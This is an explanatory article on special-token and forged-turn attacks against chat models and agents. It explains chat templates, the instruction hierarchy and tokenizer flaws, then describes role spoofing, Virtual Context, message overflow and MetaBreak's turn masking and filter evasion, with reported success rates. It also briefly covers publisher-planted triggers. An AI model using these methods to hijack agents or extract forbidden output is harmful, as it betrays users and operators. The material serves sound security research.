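# Special token attacks and prompt-state manipulation in large language models

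## What are special tokens, and how do they steer a chat model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Qwen are large language models further trained on conversation. They receive all their input as one long sequence, which can include the operator's instructions, the user's questions, web pages and files returned by tools, and the assistant's own earlier replies. A small number of special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, who sent it, where reasoning ends and the answer begins, and when the model should stop. Special token attacks forge these markers or make the model produce them at the wrong moment. Prompt-state manipulation is the wider class of attacks that distort the model's interpretation of the conversation, whether through false markers or by damaging what the model retains of its input.

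These attacks matter most for agents, models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account. An agent reads text written by strangers in the same sequence as its instructions.

### From text to vectors

A program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens, usually words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number, its id, before the model processes it. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a common method called byte pair encoding, which builds a set of tokens from a large body of text so that the text can be written with few of them. These ordinary tokens, called subwords, number 151,643 according to Qwen's *Key Concepts*. As a rule of thumb, each covers three to four characters of English, and the word "tokenization" is split into "token" and "ization".

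The id is only a row number. The model contains a table *E* with one row for each token in the vocabulary, each row a list of numbers learned in training, and the id *t* picks out the row *E*ₜ. That row is the token's input vector, also called its embedding. The software adds information about the token's position, as Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *MetaBreak*, a study of jailbreaks built on special tokens. From the vectors of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ the model then computes a probability for every possible next token:

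P(*t*ₙ₊₁ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ)

The software picks the next token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation. A reply of a few hundred words takes a few hundred steps. The procedure doesn't record where a token came from, so text the model wrote and text someone else supplied enter the next step in the same way, as token ids in order.

A special token is a row that the developers add to this table by hand. It has an id and a vector like any other row, but it doesn't represent ordinary text. Qwen's *Tokenization*, a note written for the earlier Qwen-7B, explains that, in theory, special tokens do not occur in input texts and are added only after the tokenizer has processed the text. Their written forms exist "for ease of reference". Most problems arise when practice differs from this theory.

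### The chat template

Training on a large body of text produces a base model, which does little more than continue documents. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on conversations written in a fixed format. According to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*, the chat is still a sequence of tokens, and the model still only continues it. Two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different formats: one puts a pair of instruction marks around each user message, while the other puts a role marker before every message. Either model would perform far worse with the other's format.

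The chat template, a small program stored with the model, turns a list of messages into the marked-up sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, a guide to training, reproduces Qwen2's template, which is a few lines long. For each message, the template writes a marker that opens the turn, the role's name, the content, and a marker that closes the turn. If the caller supplies no system message, the template adds its own. At the end, it can open an assistant turn and leave it unfinished, so that a reply is the natural continuation. Without that opening, the model may go on writing the user's message.

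The guide that OpenAI (2025) published for harmony, the format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, includes an example that shows how much the template adds. A user asks about the weather in San Francisco and, some seconds later, sees only the reply that it is sunny and 20 degrees.

The model receives a start token, the word "system", a token that separates this header from the content, a few lines with the model's name, the date and the desired amount of reasoning, and an end token. Next comes a developer message in the same format, which contains an instruction to use a friendly tone and a list of functions the model may call. The user's question follows in the same format, and then the opening of an assistant message, which the model continues. It first writes a short piece of reasoning that it needs the weather function, under a label that keeps this text from the user. It then opens a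 message addressed to that function, gives San Francisco as the location, and ends with a call token. This token causes the server to stop the model, run the function, and add a message with the function's name in the header and its output as the content. The server then opens another assistant message and runs the model on the whole sequence again. The model writes the answer and a return token, and the server stops it.

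Qwen3 arranges the same exchange differently. It puts the reasoning between two reasoning markers and the function call between two tool-call markers. The function's output comes back inside a user turn, between two tool-response markers. Qwen says that tool results "are treated as special user messages". If the function returns a stranger's web page, only those two markers separate the page's text from the user's own words.

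### Kinds of special token

The markers in these examples do a handful of jobs. The table gives the tokens that Qwen and gpt-oss have for each, with ids from OpenAI's guide and from a forum answer on a Qwen tokenizer, *How to understand the special tokens?*

| Job | Qwen | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Open a turn and name its role | One token (151644), then the role name as ordinary text | One token (200006), then the role name and other details as text, then a token that ends the header (200008) |
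| Close a turn | One token (151645) | One token (200007) |
| End a document or a reply | An end-of-document token (151643) between training documents; a reply ends with the turn-closing token | A return token (200002) |
| Mark off reasoning | A pair of tokens (151667, 151668) | A channel token (200005), then the channel's name |
| Handle tools | One pair around a call (151657, 151658), another around a result (151665, 151666) | A call token at the end of a request (200012) and a token that announces its data type (200003) |
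| Stand in for images and video | Start and end markers (151652, 151653), a placeholder for images (151655) and one for video (151656) | None |

Other model families vary the pattern. Meta's Llama 3 puts the role name between two header tokens. Liquid AI's *chat template* for LFM3 includes a token for the start of the whole conversation, in addition to the usual turn and reasoning markers. An image placeholder reserves positions in the sequence, which the software fills with vectors computed from the image.

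The word "special" also has a narrower technical sense, which causes confusion. In a tokenizer's files, every added token has a flag that says whether it is special. In the Qwen list, the turn and image markers are flagged as special, but the tool and reasoning markers are not. The flag makes no difference to the model, since each marker is one id with one vector. It does affect software that relies on the flag to decide which tokens to treat with care.

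### Control flow and prompt state

These tokens control whose turn it is, whose instructions count, whether the model is reasoning, calling a tool or answering, and when it stops. This control is split between the model, which has learned what usually follows each token, and the server, which checks the output for stop tokens and tool calls. The model and the server can handle these tokens inconsistently.

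In July 2023, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini was having GPT-4 write code for a tokenizer when the reply broke off and turned into a text about obesity. The model had written an end-of-document token. In *Little Bobby*, Carlini (2023) plausibly guesses that the server was waiting for the token that ends a chat reply, while the model treated the document as finished and began another. GPT-4 ignored the end-of-document token when it appeared in the user's input. Carlini reported the bug to OpenAI, which was not worried about anyone exploiting it.

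Control flow depends in turn on the prompt state, which is the model's estimate of where the conversation stands: who said what, which turn is open, and what has been established so far. The model has to infer this state from its input, because no protected register stores it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes messages, tool calls and tool outputs as all "part of a single stream of tokens".

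Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which use attention to draw information from earlier tokens. At each position, the model can look back at every token before it. It could therefore identify who is speaking by finding the last genuine turn marker and reading the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues point out that a transformer with only two layers could do this, though large models may not have learned to do it this way. A recurrent model instead keeps a fixed-size memory, called its hidden state, which it updates with every new token. It cannot look up information that an update has overwritten.

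The end-of-turn token has no meaning that a reader would notice, but a model's inclination to refuse can show up in its internal activations there. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarized in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026), found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the neighboring end-of-turn token grouped by whether the model refused, regardless of harmfulness. A model can therefore register a request as harmful and still comply.

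### The instruction hierarchy

Early chat models learned to follow instructions without learning which ones to ignore, so a command in a web page had about as good a chance as a command from the user. The usual remedy is the instruction hierarchy, an order of precedence that developers train into the model for cases of conflict: system above user, user above tool output. OpenAI (2024), in the first version of its Model Spec, a public account of how its models should behave, tied the priority of an instruction to the role of the message that contains it. The harmony guide of 2025 has five ranks, system, developer, user, assistant and tool, in descending order. (Its developer message holds what most people call the system prompt.)

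The Model Spec also stated that the application always sets the role and the model never does. In the application, the role is a separate field that an attacker who writes a web page cannot change. Once the template has rendered the conversation, however, the role is a word after a marker, so the hierarchy can be no more secure than the model's interpretation of such words. A model that reliably follows its user's instructions will follow those in a web page just as reliably if it mistakes the page for a user message. The more strictly the model ranks its sources, the more an attacker gains by posing as a higher-ranked one.

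### One string, two encodings

Whether an attacker can produce a genuine marker depends on the tokenizer. In Qwen3, the token that opens a turn is written as twelve characters that anyone can type. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces these characters from a poisoned tool result into the model. The tokenizer may convert them to the reserved id that marked every real turn boundary in the model's chat training, or it may split them into six subwords as ordinary text. Both versions decode to the same text. The request, the served text and the audit log are therefore identical, and an investigator cannot tell from the log which version the model received.

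The defender, not the attacker, controls whether a marker string in a message becomes a special token, because the tokenizer runs on the server. Defenders often don't use this control. In the intended design, as Edelman and colleagues describe it, only the template can introduce a special token, and the same string from a user or a tool becomes several ordinary tokens. Zhan and colleagues found that version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a common program for serving open models, turned marker strings into reserved ids in both user messages and tool results. This happens when the template pastes all the messages into one string before the tokenizer reads it, because nothing in that string marks which characters came from the template. An option in Hugging Face's tokenizers encodes the strings as subwords instead, at least for tokens that have the "special" flag. The effect of this choice varies by model,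 but for some models it accounts for most of the attack's success.

Developers have sometimes knowingly made unsafe tokenization the default. Qwen-7B's tokenizer at first treated marker strings as plain text, so a line of code that prints the end-of-document marker became eight ordinary token ids. Qwen's developers then changed the default, and the same line became four ids, one of them reserved. In their note on tokenization, they call the old behavior correct but say it conflicted with the "(albeit unsafe) practice in the community" and made extra work for developers. A comment in the code change, *refactor tokenization and update readme*, notes that prevention of injection attacks is now off by default.

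### The comparison with SQL injection

ChatGPT's first models expected their input in a format called ChatML. Microsoft, which offered GPT-3.5-Turbo to its own customers, told them that OpenAI had trained the model on special tokens that separate the parts of the prompt. In a 2023 note on ChatML, OpenAI showed two ways to write a conversation. The first is a list that keeps special tokens and text as separate items. The second is a single string, which OpenAI labeled unsafe because any user can inject special tokens by typing their syntax, "similar to SQL injections".

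Programs query databases in SQL. A careless program pastes a visitor's input directly into a query, so a visitor who enters SQL instead of a name can make the database execute it. In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* that a tokenizer makes the same error when it parses special tokens out of input strings, since user input is untrusted data. With the default settings of Llama 3's tokenizer, an end-of-text marker in the middle of an ordinary sentence became the real token. Karpathy wanted tokenizers to stop parsing such strings altogether and leave special tokens to separate code, and he expected about half of the code in use to have bugs of this kind. Willison (2024), in a note of the same title, gave a second example from Microsoft's small model Phi-3, where the marker for the assistant's turn becomes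 one token id or six depending on a single setting.

The comparison with a database holds for the tokenizer but not for the model. A database that receives a query and its data separately will never execute the data. Correct tokenization gives no such guarantee, because the model still reads untrusted text in the same stream as everything else and may treat a marker spelled out in subwords as a real one. In a 2023 note, OpenAI hoped that marking the source of each piece of text would help to "eventually solve" injections. In 2026 tests by Edelman and colleagues, imitation markers still worked on every model, even though the tokenizer handled them as ordinary text.

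The usual measure of such failures is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. If 40 of 400 attempts succeed, the rate is 10 percent, and a rise to 60 successes is a rise of 5 percentage points. Tests define success differently. Zhan and colleagues use two benchmarks. In InjecAgent, an attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool, while in AgentDojo the tools must also run and the attacker's aim must be achieved. As a baseline, Edelman and colleagues also measure how often the model carries out the same request for the real user, since a model that would refuse the user too has not shown that it can tell the two apart. For these reasons, rates from different studies are seldom comparable, and comparisons within one study are more reliable.

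### What the template changes by itself

Special tokens change a model's behavior even without an attack. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested eight open chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with one to nine billion parameters. The study ran each model with its chat template and on plain text without it, and also ran its base version for comparison. It used forty prompts, ten of which invited the model to talk about itself, and ran each prompt ten times in each of the three setups. Another language model scored the 9,600 replies, and its scores agreed closely with Maczan's own on a sample of 87.

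On prompts about the self, the models gave disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" in 53 percent of replies with their chat template and 36 percent without it. The base models did so in 12 percent. Claims to feel or wonder rose from 1 percent of replies with the template to 15 percent without it. Removing the template shifted all eight models in the same direction, with no change to their weights.

Maczan then looked inside three of the models for a direction in their activations that controls disclaimers, computed by subtracting the average activations of replies without disclaimers from the average of those with them. Adding this direction to models running without a template brought disclaimers back to about the template's rate or above it. The rate rose from 33 to 53 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 52 percent with the template, and from 52 to 75 percent in Gemma 2 9B, the same as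 with the template. In Qwen 2.5 7B, however, a random direction of the same size also shifted the rate, by 25 points, and Maczan could not explain why. The design has another weakness, which is that it switches the whole template on or off. Some templates, such as Qwen2's, include a default system message, and a sentence telling the model it is a helpful assistant could explain part of the change independently of the special tokens.

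A narrower experiment removes that doubt for one model, Qwen3.8-27B. Its template normally puts an empty reasoning block, a pair of markers with no reasoning between them, before an earlier assistant message. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that when this block is left out and the model, with reasoning switched off, has to say whose message it is, the probability that it answers "you" for its own message falls from 0.79 to 0.10. Hiding the two tokens that the template adds to assistant messages in gpt-oss-20b lowers the share of its own messages that the model claims only from 0.77 to 0.61, and in gpt-oss-120b from 0.97 to 0.94. Models evidently differ in how much they rely on their markers to recognize their own words.

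## What counts as an attack on control flow, and how does it differ from a jailbreak or a prompt injection?

The terms in this field are unsettled. Researchers use "special token attack" loosely, for anything from a fake user message to a string that crashes a server, and "prompt-state manipulation" is not a standard term. Attacks on control flow all give false control signals to the model or to the software that runs it. An attacker who flatters a model, or invents a story in which the forbidden thing is allowed, relies on the meaning of the words instead.

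The same trick goes by several names. Edelman and colleagues call it role spoofing when text in a tool result impersonates the user. Sessionize's *Hijacking AI Agents with Special Token Injection (STI)* (2025), the listing for a talk at the hacker convention DEF CON, describes reserved tokens that the model treats as "privileged control-flow instructions". The name often depends on the author's purpose. Of the earlier papers on forged special tokens that Edelman and colleagues review, three use the tokens to strengthen jailbreaks and one uses them as part of prompt injections.

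Role spoofing, in which the attacker pretends to be someone else, is also easy to confuse with role-play, a common kind of jailbreak that involves asking the model to pretend.

### Where published taxonomies put these attacks

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sorted 272 studies of prompt security by attack technique, by defense and by the model weakness that an attack exploits. The first weakness on their list, "format exploitation", covers attackers who ask for forbidden material as a code block, a table or a set of tags, because safety training generalizes poorly to unusual formats, and attackers who disguise a request as a translation or a summary. Tokenization is in the list of techniques, as one of several learned processes that an attacker can subvert. Neither entry mentions special tokens, although the name "format exploitation" could also describe forged markers. The experiments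 in *SoK* also leave out methods that are specific to one model or provider, which may exclude forged turns, since an attacker has to write them in the format of a particular model family.

Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Educational LLMs*, do mention special tokens. Their taxonomy of fifty attacks, meant for schools and universities, puts them under jailbreaks, in a subtype called the token-level jailbreak. A separate entry, token manipulation, covers replacing, removing and reordering tokens to get a wrong output, and they note that each of these two entries could go under the other. They rate both as difficult, on the ground that the attacker needs detailed technical knowledge of the model. That is reasonable for someone who searches through thousands of token sequences for one that works. It doesn't fit a forged turn, because developers of open models publish their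 markers and anyone can type them. (One of the attacks they consider most critical, "token smuggling", has nothing to do with special tokens despite its name. It means splitting a banned word into pieces that a filter won't recognize.)

In *Token Injection*, presented at the security conference Black Hat Europe, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a separate class of attack "beyond prompt injection". They define token injection as putting reserved control tokens into the input in order "to manipulate the Internal State of the inference engine". By this definition, the target is the serving software, regardless of how the model interprets the conversation. The abstract, in Black Hat's *Token Injection* (2025), is broader and includes manipulation of the model's inference as well as crashes. The root cause they give, control tokens traveling in the same stream as user data, applies equally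 to forged turns, so their explanation covers more attacks than their definition does.

The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has no class for special tokens in its section on generative AI. It sorts attacks first by the attacker's goal (disrupting a service, corrupting its results, stealing information or misusing the model) and then by what the attacker controls. One technique can appear under several goals. The section's only example with a special token is listed under disruption. In it, a web page asks the model to begin every sentence with an end-of-text token, and the user gets an empty reply. The model follows an ordinary instruction from a third party that doesn't imitate another speaker, and the harm comes from the token the model then writes.

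The 2026 survey *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* (Zhou, Sun and Meng) traces 43 jailbreak methods to four weaknesses. Models have seen too little of some kinds of text during training. They have learned human habits, such as deferring to authority, that attackers can exploit. Long or cluttered prompts draw their attention away from the harmful part. Once they have begun a reply, they seldom reconsider it. The fourth weakness is the closest to special token attacks, because an attacker can forge the beginning of an assistant message, but a forged user message fits none of the four. This is partly because the survey covers jailbreaks, so it has no reason to include attacks in which an email makes an agent do something legal.

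### Goal and technique

Some of these classes describe an attacker's goal, and others describe the method. Mixing goals with methods has caused a long dispute over the two most common terms, jailbreak and prompt injection. Surveys often list them side by side, as Xu and Parhi (2025) do for attacks on a finished model in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*. Li and Fung call such taxonomies "conceptually muddled" in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, arguing that a jailbreak is an objective and prompt injection is a technique, so the two cannot be rival categories. Blue41's *Prompt Injection 101*, a post from the Belgian university KU Leuven, makes the same distinction and adds that injections are also used for other purposes, such as phishing and stealing confidential data.

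NIST has changed how it classifies jailbreaks and prompt injections. Willison (2024) criticized an earlier edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for treating jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts both under direct prompting attacks, a broader category in which the attacker is the system's main user. It defines a jailbreak by its intent, which is to get around restrictions on output, and a direct injection by its position, as instructions appended to more trusted ones. The categories still overlap, because NIST also lists jailbreaking among the techniques a third party can use in an indirect injection.

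In *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, Fogel (2025) instead defines both terms by mechanism, so that a jailbreak attacks the safety training inside the model, while a prompt injection exploits the way an application joins trusted and untrusted text. The distinction is useful in practice because a filter built to catch jailbreaks may miss an indirect injection, which need not ask for anything forbidden. But a forged turn can fit both definitions. A user who forges an assistant message to obtain forbidden advice is trying to defeat the safety training by exploiting the mixture of trusted and untrusted text.

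It is better to define jailbreaks by their goal and prompt injections by their technique, although Li and Fung define the technique very broadly. They count every attack through the prompt as prompt injection, even when a user flatters a chatbot into breaking its rules. The difference is clearest when the injection is indirect. An email that makes an assistant forward the user's messages is an injection but not a jailbreak, since assistants normally forward mail. A user who talks a chatbot into giving forbidden advice has jailbroken it without any third party. A web page that makes an assistant produce forbidden text is both an injection and a jailbreak.

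Special token attacks don't all belong to one category. The same markers can help a user obtain forbidden output, which is a jailbreak, or help a stranger's email take over an agent, which is a prompt injection. They can also crash a server, which is neither in the usual sense.

Special token attacks resemble SQL injection more closely than ordinary prompt injection does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces SQL injection and several other classic vulnerabilities to systems that handle data as instructions. A typed marker that the tokenizer converts to a reserved token ID crosses a formal boundary between data and instructions, while a plain injected sentence does not.

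### A classification by what is altered

Attacks on control flow are most usefully grouped by what the attacker alters, because that is what a defense has to protect. An attacker can change who seems to be speaking, for example by forging a turn or a tool result. An attacker can also change whether and how long the model reasons or writes, using a false end-of-reasoning marker or a prompt that keeps it going. Other attacks damage what the model retains, as when a few tokens overwrite the hidden state of a recurrent model. Others disrupt the software that runs the model. For example, an image placeholder with no corresponding image may be enough to crash it.

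A full description of an attack also identifies the attacker and the harm. The attacker may be the user, someone who wrote something the model reads, or the model's publisher, who controls its weights and chat template. These roughly match what NIST calls query access, resource control and model control. The harm may be forbidden output, a hijacked action, a wrong answer or an outage. NIST counts loss of privacy as a separate goal, but data is usually stolen through forbidden output, when the model prints a secret, or through a hijacked action, when an agent sends the data somewhere.

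The table gives one example for each combination of attacker and target, followed by the harm. The examples show what each attacker could attempt, not how often such attacks occur.

| What is altered | User | Author of content the model reads | Publisher of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who seems to be speaking | Forges an earlier assistant reply that agrees to help: forbidden output | Forges a user message inside an email: hijacked action | Writes a template that presents hidden text as the operator's: hijacked action |
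| Whether and how long the model reasons or writes | Finds a prompt that keeps the model from finishing: outage | Plants a false end of reasoning in a document: wrong answer | Trains the model to skip its reasoning when a trigger appears: wrong answer |
| What the model retains | Erases the operator's rules from memory: forbidden output | Erases what the model has read in other documents: wrong answer | Trains the model to disregard earlier text when a trigger appears: wrong answer |
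| The software that runs the model | Sends an image placeholder without an image: outage | Puts the same placeholder in a web page: outage | Puts code in the template that stops the server: outage |

Special tokens alone don't determine which row an attack belongs in. *ThinkTrap*, for example, searches for prompts that cause very long or endless generation in commercial services whose internals the attacker cannot see. The search runs over tokens in general, so the attack belongs in the second row even if the prompt it finds contains nothing that looks like a marker. One special token can also belong in several rows. An end-of-text token may stop a reply early or lead the model to treat everything before it as a separate document.

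### One aim in three forms

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the day's email, and a stranger wants it to add a lunch to the user's calendar. Adding a lunch is harmless, so safety training gives the assistant no reason to refuse, which makes it easier to see what else goes wrong. Edelman and colleagues built one of their tests from tasks like these, in settings that include calendars, email, documents and climate control. They drew the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool, so a request was illegitimate only because of where it came from.

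The stranger might use persuasion rather than orders, writing in the email that everyone settled on this lunch last week, that the user missed the previous one, and that it would be a pity if the user forgot again. An assistant that adds the entry may understand that a stranger wrote the email, and may be trying to help the user. It is wrong about the facts, or about what the user would want.

With a plain injected instruction, the email contains a sentence telling the assistant to add the lunch. An assistant that obeys may still know where the sentence came from. Its error is treating an email it was asked to summarize as a source of authority over what it does.

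In a forged turn, part of the email imitates the end of the tool result and the start of a new user message that asks for the lunch. The assistant can follow the instruction hierarchy strictly and still add the entry, because it mistakes that part of the email for a message from the user. Many other attacks, as Edelman and colleagues note, try to make the model ignore the hierarchy instead.

This also shows why the forged turn fits poorly into the existing lists. In Hong and colleagues' scheme, the email with the plain instruction exploits "overreliance on user instructions", which they define as carrying out instructions regardless of where they come from. A model that falls for a forged turn may give great weight to where instructions come from, but it has accepted false evidence about their source.

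The calendar looks the same in all three cases, so the developer can't identify the error from the outcome alone, and a fix for one case may not work for the others. A rule against obeying instructions found in emails directly addresses the plain injection. It does little against the persuasive email, which contains no instruction, or the forged turn, which the assistant doesn't take to be part of an email. In practice, attackers combine the forms, for example by phrasing the forged message as the user would and giving a plausible reason for the request.

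### Borderline cases

Some attacks work at the level of tokens without forging any signal. The best known adds an optimized suffix to a forbidden request. An algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient uses the model's gradients to find a string, often gibberish, that makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Li and Fung describe later work that replaced the fixed opening the algorithm aims for with openings chosen to suit each model, which raised the success rate on Llama 3 from 14 to 80 percent. Such a suffix consists of ordinary tokens and isn't disguised as text from another source, so it is better described as a jailbreak than as an attack on control flow.

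A related method, Neural Exec, is harder to classify. It searches for strings that make a model carry out an instruction hidden in a document. If a string works by making the model treat the document's text as a user's request, it has the same effect as a forged marker without looking like one. The success rate alone doesn't show whether this happens, so one would also have to test whether the model treats the text as the user's.

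Unusual segmentation resembles the problem of one string with two encodings, but it involves no reserved id. A string of *n* characters can be divided in up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, because each of the *n* − 1 gaps between characters can be cut or left uncut. The vocabulary rules out many of these divisions, but the number left still grows exponentially with length. A tokenizer always produces the same division of a given string, and models train on that one. Li and Fung describe an attack that searches the other divisions of a harmful request for one that the model can still interpret but no longer refuses. The attacker must supply token ids directly, so the attack does not work on a service that accepts only text or retokenizes all input. This is again a jailbreak, because the attack does not change how the model identifies speakers or when it stops generating.

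In Crescendo, a gradual drift attack described by NIST, the user begins with harmless questions and moves step by step toward the forbidden one, so that each request looks like a small extension of the last. This affects what the model takes to be established, but its record of the conversation is accurate because the user sent those messages and the model wrote those replies. An attacker who instead forges a similar history, without having the conversation, is attacking control flow.

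Instructions planted in long-term memory are mostly a delayed form of indirect injection. Atta, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)*, argue that they are a separate class because the planted text can stay inactive across sessions until some condition triggers it. They ran 1,700 test cases on five models and report that up to 49 percent succeeded on the less protected ones. The tests combine four methods, including malicious tools that imitate legitimate ones, so the overall figure doesn't isolate the effect of the delay. Delay does make an attack harder to trace, but a model that obeys the stored text makes the same error about authority as it would with a new email. The exception is a method in which the planted text redefines the user's role. The model then begins a later session with false information about who the user is, much as if someone had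 forged a turn.

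## How does a forged turn take over a chat model or an agent?

A forged turn works because the model reads one continuous sequence and has to infer from the markers who wrote each part. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write a conversation with a single user message as

*b* *r*₁ *m* *e* *b* *r*₂

Here *b* opens a turn, *r*₁ names the user, *m* is the user's message, and *e* closes the turn. The second *b* and *r*₂ open the assistant's turn, which the model continues. The template supplies everything except *m*, so an attacker normally controls only *m*.

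To gain more control, the attacker puts markers inside *m*. The text closes the current turn, opens another under a different role, and supplies its content. If the model treats the markers as real turn boundaries, it continues the conversation as if that role had written the forged turn.

The role an attacker forges depends on their aim. A user who wants forbidden output usually forges an assistant turn that has already begun to comply. An outside attacker whose text reaches an agent through a tool usually forges a user turn, which outranks a tool result. Longer forgeries combine the two by ending the tool result, adding an assistant reply that seems to finish the original task, and then adding a forged user request.

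The position of the false markers may matter as well as the role they name. In *Separator Injection Attack*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed a strong positional bias tied to role separators, the markers that divide one speaker from the next, and found that inserting separators can trigger it. They attribute the bias to the dialogue format. In ordinary chat data, the message that needs an answer comes last, just before the assistant's turn, so a false separator could plausibly make the text after it look like the current request.

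### Answers the model never began

In the early experiments, the attacker was the user. A model is much more likely to fulfill a forbidden request if its reply begins with agreement. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) optimizes a suffix to elicit that opening, whereas *Virtual Context* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2024) puts it directly in the input. The attacker writes the request, then the marker that separates the user's message from the model's reply, and then a short phrase of agreement. If the model processes the marker as genuine, it treats the phrase as the start of its own answer.

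They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna-13B, Mixtral and Llama 2 70B on harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. With no other jailbreak, the false opening raised the average success rate from about 1 percent to 55 percent, and the rate on Llama 2 from 1 to 50 percent. It also strengthened existing jailbreaks, raising GCG's average rate from 10 to 65 percent and that of PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, from 29 to 69 percent. The gain was smaller for DeepInception, which hides the request in nested stories and became less successful on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna when combined with the false opening.

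These rates are on the high side because any reply without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success. However, GPT-4's ratings of the replies for harm, on a scale from 1 to 5, support the overall result. Replies to direct requests averaged 1.3, and replies to those with the false opening averaged 3.8.

The GPT results also leave some doubt about the mechanism. OpenAI had not published the markers of its closed models, so Zhou and colleagues used the ones known from GPT-2 and could not confirm that they matched. They checked whether each reply began as the false opening required. With three of the four jailbreaks, at most 7 percent of GPT-4's replies did, yet the success rates reached 69 to 84 percent. Something other than the model processing the forged text as its own output probably explains much of that increase. Their example prompt also disguises the wording of the request, which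 can weaken refusals without any forged marker.

Jiang and colleagues tested much the same idea under the name message overflow. The attacker's text runs past the end of the user's turn into the space reserved for the reply, so the sequence becomes *b r*₁ *m e b r*₂ *s*, where *s* is the start of the desired answer. They count several earlier attacks as cases of message overflow. Their other attack, format mismatch, removes the template's markers or replaces them with another template's, without forging a turn. They reason that the model learned to follow a format but the user doesn't have to.

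They ran both attacks on eight models with all 520 AdvBench requests. The table gives the percentage of replies that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect unsafe content, classified as harmful. The stock opening was the same few words for every request. A model without safety training wrote the tailored openings, several for each request.

| Model | Direct request | Markers removed | Stock opening | Tailored openings |
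|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7 | 40.4 | 89.4 | 95.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9 | 55.6 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 12.7 | 36.4 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 84.2 | 94.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3 | 76.9 | 51.0 | 66.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1 | Not possible | 83.5 | 91.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0 | Not possible | 8.5 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0 | Not possible | 24.2 | 48.1 |

Claude 2.1 resisted the stock opening but not the tailored ones, so the wording of a false turn can matter as much as its markers. Llama 2 was the most resistant open model, but the attack still succeeded on it about a third of the time, up from a baseline of zero.

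In a smaller test with 50 requests, removing the markers made the opening words of a harmful reply about ten billion times more probable on average. Replacing them with another model family's format had a much smaller effect. With OpenAI's ChatML markers, Llama 3 gave harmful replies to only 0.2 percent of requests, although Vicuna did so for 38 percent. In most of these models, safety training seems to carry over to an unfamiliar template, but much less well to plain text with no template. This is consistent with how open chat models tend to lose some of their assistant-like manner when their template is missing.

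### How a platform's own markers disrupt the attack

These results are for models from 2023 and 2024 and did not hold up well in a later test. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues tried both methods again on Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B and Phi-4, using 440 requests and a judge to determine whether each reply provided what was requested. Direct requests succeeded 28 percent of the time on average, compared with 35 percent for Virtual Context, 29 percent for message overflow and 26 percent for format mismatch.

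The main obstacle is that an online service wraps the user's text in its own template. The formula for message overflow ends with *s*, the false beginning of the answer, and the attack depends on nothing coming after *s*. On a real platform, the server adds another assistant header there, so *s* looks like a separate, earlier assistant message and the model starts a new one. Chat models are trained on few conversations with consecutive assistant messages, and they often refuse in this case.

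In a manual check of Virtual Context replies, the deception failed at the phrase of agreement. Llama 3.3 deciphered the disguised text in 89 percent of the sampled cases but always treated the phrase as part of the user's question rather than the start of its own answer. Only Phi-4 often continued from the phrase, doing so in half the cases.

Zhu and colleagues built the MetaBreak attack to overcome this, and it has four components. Response injection plants the false beginning of an answer. Turn masking includes several short assistant messages in a row, so that the header the platform adds fits an established pattern. A third component gets prompts past content filters, and cut the share that Llama Guard flagged from 80 to 19 percent. The fourth, semantic mimicry, is for platforms that strip special tokens from user input. It replaces the special tokens with ordinary ones that have similar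 input vectors.

With response injection and turn masking alone, the average success rate was 62 percent. It fell back to 29 percent without turn masking, which confirms that the platform's wrapper had been the problem. The gain varied widely between models. The success rate rose from 32 to 87 percent on Llama 3.3, but only from 32 to 45 percent on Qwen 2.5.

Persuasion did about as well as forged markers. PAP, which rewrites a request to make it more persuasive, averaged 57 percent, and GPTFuzzer, which evolves jailbreak prompts through random changes, averaged 62 percent. Combining either with MetaBreak raised the average to about 81 percent, so a false history evidently gives an attacker something that a better argument does not.

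Many of these requests are mild, as the 28 percent baseline suggests. They include drafting a lease contract and writing a Facebook post promoting a religion, so the rates do not measure how often a model gave dangerous help. In a manual check of 50 MetaBreak replies, the judge was wrong about 16 percent of those it had marked as successes and 20 percent of those it had marked as failures.

An attacker who wants forbidden output must both take over the conversation and defeat the model's safety training, and the first can succeed without the second. Among 190 failed attempts by MetaBreak, the model refused outright in only 28 percent. In another 39 percent, it continued the forged answer but filled it with harmless advice, which means it accepted the forged history but did not do what that history implied.

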